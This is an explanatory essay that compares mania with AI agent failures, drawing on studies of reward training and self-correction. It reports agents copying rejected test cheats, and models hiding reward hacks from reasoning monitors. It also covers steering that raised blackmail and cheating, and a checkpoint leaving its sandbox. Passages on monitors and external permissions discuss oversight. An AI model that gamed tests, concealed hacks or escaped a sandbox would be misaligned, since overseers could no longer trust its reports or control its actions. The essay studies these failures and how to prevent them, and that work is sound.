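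Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't indicate what is wrong, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct the error. Without it, they tended to continue as though the text so far were right, or to stop. In the terms used for patients, this looks more like a failure to start checking than an inability to detect errors.

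The 64.5% figure doesn't measure the share of mistakes that models miss in ordinary use, because the models hadn't made the tested errors themselves. A model may be worse at spotting its own errors because the gap in knowledge that produced a mistake also hides it. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, so they had the knowledge to catch at least those errors. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they didn't check.

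### How reward training can teach self-checking

Tsui found a small or even negative blind spot in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A negative score means that the model recovered more often from an error in its own text than from the same error in the user's. This is evidence against the idea that reward makes models generally less attentive to their mistakes, because the blind spot would then be largest in the models with the most reward training on reasoning.

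The table compares models on how often they reached the right answer after Tsui had put an error in their text, averaged over the three sets of problems:

| Model without extended reasoning | Accuracy | Accuracy with "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7% |
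| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4.5% | 79.3% | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 89.4% |

Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are trained with rewards for correct final answers. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning specifically to teach self-correction. Tsui credits both lines of work with inducing self-correction, and the more recent OpenThoughts-Agent comparison also found more of it after reward training.

Reward should have this effect because correcting mistakes earns more of it. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 60% of the time. If it learns to find and repair a quarter of its mistakes before giving its final answer, its success rate rises to 70%, and the extra reward strengthens the habit of checking. But lowering an inflated confidence claim from 95% to 60% earns no extra reward. The same training can therefore improve a model's error detection without improving its insight, which is roughly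 what these studies and the calibration studies together show.

Models can also learn to correct themselves without reward. Ordinary collections of example answers hardly ever show a writer correcting a mistake, and the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui trained a small Llama model to imitate 5,306 examples of this kind, with no reward, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Two DeepSeek models, also Llama models trained on reasoning examples, had blind spots 84% smaller on average than those of the models Tsui compared them with.

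The comparison in the table also doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because the paired models can differ in other ways. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 89.4% when a setting turned its reasoning on, with no change to its weights. Reward training may have made self-checking available to that model, but something as ordinary as a format can determine whether the model uses it, whereas a person's insight into their mania can't be switched on and off this way.

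### One departure and the next

In a long task, an agent has to stay on course as well as find individual errors. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 records of 22 models attempting 108 tasks with office, web and programming tools. Each model had three tries at each task. In 515 of the 2,286 complete sets of three, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once, so a simple lack of ability does not explain the failures in those sets.

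For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and counted any call to another tool as a departure. Successful runs stayed closer to this set of tools than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference wasn't detectable in the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a departure, the chance that the next call would also be a departure was 22.7 percentage points higher than after a call to a tool in the set.

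After a departure from the usual tools, the agents were more likely than not to return to them on the next call, whereas Li and Radulescu's simulated agent became trapped in its loop. A departure raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points. Because this more than doubled the baseline rate, the baseline was below 22.7% and the chance of a second departure was below about 45%. The increase still looks like a small version of the manic pattern, in which each step off course makes the next more likely.

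A departure may also be an inventive solution or a sensible response to an unexpected problem, rather than an error. Agents often call one tool several times in a row to read a long file or try different searches, which would produce consecutive departures without any failure to adjust. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task holds ability constant, but it doesn't show that one departure causes the next, because something earlier in the run may have caused both. Lee found a stronger link between successive departures in runs that failed, which fits a harmful drift but would also happen if agents in trouble tried unusual tools.

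Lee estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs that had strayed furthest when three quarters of the work was done, success among those runs could rise by 8.8 percentage points. An outside check can therefore use a warning sign that the agent doesn't act on, though the agent has no list of the tools that successful runs used.

### Rejected cheating that spreads anyway

A direct test of whether agents correct themselves is to show them that an approach has been rejected and see whether they still use it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with programming problems that each had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit a test, so an honest agent had to submit correct code that failed or report that the task was impossible. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents,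 most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, and 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too. One experiment varied only what the record contained about the cheat. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also included a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author, 68% still copied it.

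In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, almost always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated. That is about five times the rate for agents working alone, but close to the rate in another comparison. When Vaid told agents in teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. If the agents facing the reviewer had a similar expectation, seeing a rejected cheat may have added little. The audit result of 68% is well above both baselines, so it is stronger evidence that rejection does not undo a cheat's influence.

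The label made a difference, so these agents must have registered the rejection, but it didn't outweigh everything else in the record. One reason may be that honest work failed too. A rejected cheat still showed agents code that passed the faulty test, and in a further experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0 to 14%. Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits their written reasons and the effect of the labels.

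*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feedback blindness" for an agent's tendency to repeat its old plan without taking in the results of its actions. Vaid's agents didn't show this tendency, and neither do manic patients who react to losses but learn little from them. However, the rejected work in Vaid's experiment was a teammate's, so the experiment measures how agents learn from a teammate's failure rather than their own.

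Most of the effect also depended on the agent having the earlier conversation in its context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The study used only models with fixed weights and did not compare any of them with a version from before reward training. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

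### Noticing an error and not mentioning it

Many of these studies rely on what agents write about their work. An agent that doesn't mention a mistake may have missed it, or noticed it and left it out. Training can move a model from one of these cases to the other without improving its behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which this seems to have happened. The run, which was not part of any released model, applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, which would look like progress to anyone who monitored only the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning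 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's answers. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

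The model may have been hiding something it had noticed, but the result doesn't establish this. With practice, a shortcut might become so routine that the model no longer needs to work it out in words, and penalizing those words would speed this up. In either case, the written reasoning is no longer a reliable sign of what the model has registered. Not penalizing the reasoning may not fully solve the problem. Vaid cites work in which models learned to conceal reward hacking even when only their final actions were penalized, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

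The probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answers sometimes contain information about its errors that its stated confidence lacks. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained on right-or-wrong reward stated confidence that was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But its word probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time. On mathematics, the figure was only 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

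In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained programs to predict success from the internal activity of three small models as they worked as agents with databases, Python code and a computer's command line. These programs predicted success better than methods based on the text the agents produced. This shows that the models' internal activity contains signs of failure, but not that the models detect their failures, because a separate program can pick up a pattern that the agent never uses.

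An agent's actions sometimes show whether it noticed an error. To pass the faulty test in Vaid's experiments, an agent usually had to write code that gave the wrong answer for exactly the inputs in that test. It could hardly have done this without noticing that the test conflicted with the problem. Those agents detected the fault and exploited it, so training them to detect errors better would not address this behavior.

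The overconfident reviewers, by contrast, probably hadn't found the fault most of the time. Nothing penalised them for reporting a bug, and their estimates barely separated good work from bad. Some hadn't looked. One reviewer saw a plausible one-line change to a library catalogue program and gave it an 85% chance of being correct, but the change failed. Another copy of the model, told to look for problems, followed the code further, found that a later step would drop the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance.

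## Whether the causes, course and remedies match

### Overvaluing a reward and pursuing the wrong one

Suppose a shop owner has an unusually good week and signs leases on three more shops. According to the reward theory, an owner who is becoming manic signs because recent success makes the new shops look more profitable than the figures justify. The owner's goal, a profitable business, hasn't changed since last month.

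An agent that hacks its reward may correctly predict that its trick will earn a high score. In that case, the mistake is in the designers' choice of score rather than in the agent's judgment.

One way to tell these cases apart is by what the behaviour achieves. A successful hack increases the training reward, whereas a manic spending spree usually leaves people worse off by the standards they hold before and after the episode. Another way is to offer the same prize after different results. An agent whose valuation is shifting should accept worse odds for that prize after several wins, while one with a stable preference for the wrong thing should not be affected by recent results.

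Many of the failures researchers have found in agents look like the pursuit of a wrong target. The car that stopped on the slip road in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation was earning a high score, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n sampling made answers worse without changing the language model. The clearest exception is Lee and colleagues' gambling models, which sometimes raised their targets after reaching them, although mostly when the prompt told them to set a goal.

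### What reward does to an agent

An agent can overvalue reward only if it values reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for picking up litter, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise litter, seek it out and put it away.

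The policy-gradient rule shows why this is plausible. In its simplest form, the change in the weights after an action is

Δθ = η(r − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, r for the reward and b for the baseline. The last term is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. The reward only scales the change. The network need not receive r as an input, and r is no longer used once training stops. A robot that aims at clean floors and one that aims at reward would earn the same score as long as they behaved identically, so developers can't determine from the training record which one they have made.

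Turner's argument may not apply to every algorithm. The writer Gwern has countered that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum. This looks most plausible for agents that estimate future reward and use those estimates to choose each action. Li and Radulescu's simulated agent works this way, so inflating its estimates directly changes its choices. A language model trained with policy gradients need not contain such estimates, and if it doesn't, a mania-like process may have nothing to inflate.

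Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, bases his argument on the brain, which he sees as a reinforcement learning system that plans ahead and never stops learning. Its rewards include innate drives such as avoiding pain and being liked. Reward would shape nearly everything an artificial agent of this kind did. But Byrnes attributes most of the tendencies of today's language models to the text they first learned from. Turner and Byrnes therefore disagree partly because they have different systems in mind.

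Byrnes, who claims no expertise in mania, also suggests that a brain of this kind would become manic if its evaluation signal were stuck at its maximum, so that every thought seemed excellent. This would explain distractibility as well as grand plans, because each new idea would seem as good as the last. However, such a signal would give fair and unfair offers the same value, whereas Ryu and colleagues' manic patients clearly distinguished between them. A biased signal, as in Eldar and Niv's equations, fits the evidence better than one that carries no information.

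Whether an agent values reward or has merely acquired a habit may not matter for detecting reward hacking, but it matters more for stopping it. If developers close one loophole, an agent that aims at reward should look for another, while an agent with a habit has no particular reason to.

### Whether a trained system can treat a limit as binding

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the more sweeping claim that such failures occur because systems built by optimisation can't be governed by norms at all. If this is right, the analogy with mania doesn't hold. Sarma argues that a person who fails to stop still has the capacity to stop and can recover the use of it, whereas a language model never had that capacity.

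Sarma argues that a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute and have a mechanism that halts it when one is threatened, without first calculating whether halting is worthwhile. In Sarma's view, training on reward rules out both. Gradient-based training optimizes a single number, so it has to put accuracy, safety and politeness on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. It also never truly halts, because it always moves on to the best-scoring output that remains.

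Sarma is right that this kind of training needs a single number, but training uses that number to adjust the weights, and the finished network need not add up values on one scale whenever it acts. Evolution also selects for something close to a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, which is Sarma's own example of an alarm that works without calculation. Training might likewise produce a network that stops whenever it detects a certain condition. Sarma replies that people use optimisation without consisting of it, whereas language models consist of nothing else, but the claim about language models is the point in dispute.

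Sarma's argument also treats good and bad behaviour unequally. It counts a model's refusal as imitation, but if a cleverly worded prompt gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, it takes this as evidence that the model has no real boundary. No test could then show that a model has one. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. A perfect record of that length is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, and such a record couldn't establish an absolute boundary in a person either.

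A weaker version of the claim is well founded. Training a model against a behaviour often produces a tendency to avoid it that pressure can overcome, so developers who need a firm limit should enforce it outside the model. An external filter can block a payment even if it is, as Sarma sees it, a way of managing an instrument rather than a norm that the system holds.

### Episodes and fixed weights

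Manic episodes usually end within weeks or months and come with changes in sleep and energy. A model's tendency can rise and fall during training, as it did across the checkpoints that Alparslan and colleagues tested, but it stays the same once the weights are no longer updated. If a checkpoint leaves its sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, it will do so at about the same rate a year later, as long as the tests and settings are unchanged.

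Fixed weights are therefore more like the sensitivity to reward that people with bipolar disorder keep between episodes. Johnson and Fulford (2009), in *Preventing Mania*, note that this trait seems to be present throughout life, so it can't explain why an episode starts when it does. In their account, an initial success or lift in mood triggers the episode. An agent's counterpart to this trigger would have to arise within a single run, where each output becomes part of the next input.

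*COBALT* (2026) documents such loops in models that write code, receive test results and revise the code. When some tests are wrong, a model may fit its program to them and depart from the behaviour it learned in training, although its weights haven't changed. The researchers found a considerable amount of this even in the latest models they tested.

The loop depends on text, so deleting the text largely ends it, as Vaid found when a new agent took over. Nothing comparable ends a manic episode; a patient who goes somewhere with no reminders of the past month is still manic.

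### A state that builds up before cheating

The closest counterpart to an episode comes from *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three language models write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering lost data. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but no story involved cheating. They call the difference in a model's average internal activity between the two kinds of story the "task badness" direction.

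Researchers checked the measure of task badness by telling the models that a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, levelling off at about ten failures, but did not respond to M in the same way, so it was tracking failure rather than large numbers.

The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and told it not to change the tests. In the ten turns before a run's first cheat, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's internal activity. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. After the cheat, it peaked at 6.5%, then fell to 0.8% by the end of the run. In runs where the model kept failing without cheating, task badness ended at 5.6%.

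This rise, peak and fall resemble a manic episode, but the triggers are the reverse of those in the reward theory. The model's state builds up when it fails and ends when it succeeds, even if the success is fake, whereas in people prone to mania, success leads to more striving. The model's internal signals for guilt and shame also rose before it cheated, while the signal for calm fell. This pattern most resembles human desperation, or possibly irritable mania, in which a blocked goal can lead to greater effort.

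To find out whether the state causes cheating, the researchers added the task-badness direction to Qwen's activity or subtracted it. On a task where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding it raised the rate to 87%. On another task, they subtracted increasing amounts:

| Amount subtracted, as a share of overall activity | Runs with cheating | Replies pointing out the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
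| None | 97% | not reported |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column covers replies to a rejected submission in runs without cheating. At a dose of 0.25, the model still understood the problem and cheated less. But when it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts, even though the best response was to report that the task was impossible. At 0.5, in 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly claimed that the test had passed, even right after a failure message.

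At the largest dose, the model no longer registered bad outcomes, which resembles mania more closely than the cheating did. That dose also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 5.8 points, so general damage may partly explain this. The model neither cheated nor escalated, perhaps because it already treated the task as finished. Poor awareness of failure and excessive pursuit of goals tend to occur together in mania, but in this experiment the first occurred without the second.

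The natural rise in task badness was only about a tenth of the steering dose that cut cheating to 39%, so it probably explains only some of the cheating without steering. Cheating also didn't start at a fixed level of task badness, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated. The pattern was less clear in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not they led to cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on one task but not on another, where steering also had no effect.

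### Whether such states amount to a mood

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) suggests two reasons why a model might develop states of this kind. One is that they are useful. According to an influential theory, human feelings signal how fast we are approaching our goals, which helps us decide whether to persist, change strategy or give up. A model also has to use its effort efficiently. The other is that models learn from human writing, in which people making decisions usually care how things are going.

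The signal in the first explanation is close to momentum in Eldar and Niv's model, so people and AI models would share a mechanism. The second explanation implies only that AI models have learned how people write about failure. Researchers could look for the state in a model trained on text but not on reward. If the state were already at full strength in that model, the second explanation would be more likely.

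Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that these states work as emotions do. They discuss an Anthropic study of emotion-related activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which strengthening a pattern for desperation while suppressing one for calm raised the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%. They accept that such patterns affect what the model writes, but argue that a human emotion also causes changes in attention, speed and motivation that persist for a while, whereas the model's patterns influence its output like any other feature of the context.

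Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' results answer part of this objection, since steering changed how long Qwen persisted with honest fixes as well as how it worded its responses. They don't show that the state can outlast its cause. To test this, a researcher could let an agent fail ten times, allow it to succeed honestly, and then give it an unrelated task in the same conversation. Unlike a simple record of progress, a mood should carry over to the new task for a time. The sharp fall after Qwen cheated suggests that little would carry over.

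The effects of these states also vary too much to conclude that positive states generally make models reckless and negative ones make them careful. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) found that making a model's state more negative cut the probability of unsafe behaviour by 52.7%, and that lowering its arousal cut it by 21.7%. In *Breaking Bad*, however, a more negative state increased cheating. The effect may depend on whether the model is answering a risky request or failing repeatedly at a task it can't complete.

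### Treatments for mania

Lithium makes both manic and depressive episodes less frequent. If it did so by changing how people respond to wins and losses, that would support the reward theory. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* tested this in a six-week double-blind trial of 35 patients, 19 on lithium and 16 on a placebo. The patients played a gambling game at home almost every day.

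Lithium didn't change how little weight patients gave to losses, or make them more cautious after a win. It also didn't change their symptoms of mania or depression, though none of them was in an episode that needed immediate treatment. In brain scans of 22 patients, those on lithium had less activity in part of the prefrontal cortex when they saw the result of a gamble, but this finding was exploratory.

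The trial therefore provides no evidence that lithium works by correcting these habits, but it doesn't rule this out. With groups this small, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Also, 27 of the 35 patients had bipolar II disorder, which is diagnosed only in people who have never had a manic episode.

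Johnson and Fulford's GOALS programme acts more directly on the steps in the reward theory. It is for people with bipolar I disorder who are well and taking medication. After general education about the illness, participants work on staying calm after small successes, weighing the downsides of very ambitious goals, checking surges of confidence, and pacing themselves. Pacing can mean pursuing one goal at a time or protecting sleep.

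In the part on confidence, participants compare records of their mood and confidence. Most had never considered that a surge of confidence might reflect their mood more than their ability, and had used such moments to push ahead. Participants then come up with ways to check for overconfidence, such as looking at their past record or asking someone else's opinion.

Ten people completed the programme, attending 13 weekly sessions on average. Their average score fell from 5.2 to 1.9 on a clinician-rated mania scale where 16 or more indicates an episode. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.2 to 6.4 points. The study had no control group, the raters knew that everyone had received the treatment, and nobody followed up to see whether participants relapsed. Some of the fall could be high scores returning to normal. The programme shows that therapists can turn the theory into a treatment,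 but it has not yet shown that the treatment prevents mania.

Better relapse prevention is needed. Johnson and Fulford cite evidence that at least half of patients on medication alone relapse within a year, and that up to 60% have another manic episode within two years of an educational programme. They note that the psychological treatments with a clear effect on mania focus heavily on getting patients to take their medication, so the benefit may not come from changing how people pursue goals.

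The advantage of planning while well is that the person's judgement is sound, but plans differ in how much insight they require during an episode. A checklist for overconfidence works only if someone who feels certain still stops to consult it. Giving a relative control of the bank account, as Coryell advises, doesn't depend on the person's insight. The equivalent for an agent is a set of permissions that its operators fix before the run and that it can't change.

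### Retraining an agent

Developers can change an agent's weights directly, which is more precise than any treatment for mania. If the agent was trained toward the wrong target, they can correct the reward and retrain it. Damani and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence, and Prasad did it by removing the penalty that had made grid agents reckless. Correcting the reward would not help someone whose goals were sound but whose valuation had shifted.

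Retraining can also worsen the problem it is meant to fix. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that if cheating both relieves a state of mounting failure and earns reward, training on impossible tasks could teach a model to respond to failure by cheating. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, which would also give agents an honest way to end a series of failures.

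### Regulating an agent while it runs

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a controller that tries to keep a model calm without retraining it. A small language model rates each incoming message for intensity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional tone, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The controller itself is an ordinary program that never sees the text. It calculates

provocation = intensity × max(0, −tone)

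and adds a multiple of this to a running total called arousal, from which it subtracts a fixed amount every turn. If arousal gets too high, the controller instructs the main model to respond to the evidence rather than the hostility, and where possible makes its output less random.

Sharma tested four models with and without the controller, and had all four rate the replies. The replies were calmer with the controller in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and judge, and the difference was significant in 13. The average improvement on a five-point scale ranged from 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm, to 1.48 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

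The formula guarantees that arousal will fall when hostility stops. Sharma nevertheless treats recovery as the clearest evidence that the controller works, because arousal fell once the hostile user apologised. The judges' ratings, which were low during the apologies, are better evidence. A fixed instruction to stay calm might work as well as the controller, but Sharma has not yet compared them.

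The controller would monitor the wrong signals in an agent that resembles a manic patient. A message with a tone of −0.8 and an intensity of 0.9 produces a provocation of 0.72, but the same message with a tone of +0.8 produces zero. An agent that receives news of one win after another could therefore keep raising its stakes while the measured provocation stayed at zero. The controller also checks for repetition, but in the incoming messages rather than in the agent's actions. A version for elation would have to monitor the agent's stakes and goals, and distinguish growing recklessness from a justified response to good news.

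### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Outside checks don't require anyone to know why an agent goes wrong, but it matters who does the checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

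The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The two goals could not both be met, because 28 patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for at most 14. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

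Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing cases, and to fix the problem once they had found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that someone else will help.

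Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap. When one programmer was made safety lead, with authority to change any file, the share of cases caught was on average 26 percentage points higher than in an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety document, the gain was 32 points. Combining the safety lead and the document was also the most reliable remedy in a second task, recommending news articles, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

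A safety lead and a relative who controls a manic patient's finances both have authority to step in, but the two arrangements work for different reasons. The safety lead was a copy of the same model as its teammates, so the team could already recognise the danger but lacked an agent whose job was to act on it. Mania impairs judgement itself, so making patients responsible for their own finances would not help, but a relative can help because they are not ill.

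Human reviewers can fail too. Sarma warns that when AI speeds up work, organisations tend to raise reviewers' quotas until the reviewers only have time to check whether an output looks right.

### Remedies that depend on the cause

Spending caps, independent reviewers and safety leads would help with almost any unreliable decision-maker, so their success would be little evidence of a shared cause. Correcting a reward and restarting a run act on specific causes, but neither cause is the one the reward theory proposes for mania.

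Of the remedies considered here, the confidence checks in the GOALS programme come closest to acting on a mechanism that people and agents might share, because they target the effect of success on confidence. Researchers could test these checks by requiring some copies of an agent to compare their confidence with their past record after each win, before raising their stakes. Other copies would make the same comparison equally often, but after losses or at random.

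If success inflates an agent's confidence, the checks should reduce escalation most when they follow wins. If the timing makes no difference, the checks probably just help the agent decide carefully in general. Patients could join a similar trial while well, with a phone prompting some of them after successes and others at random times. If prompts after successes worked better in both trials, that would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than any remedy has yet provided.
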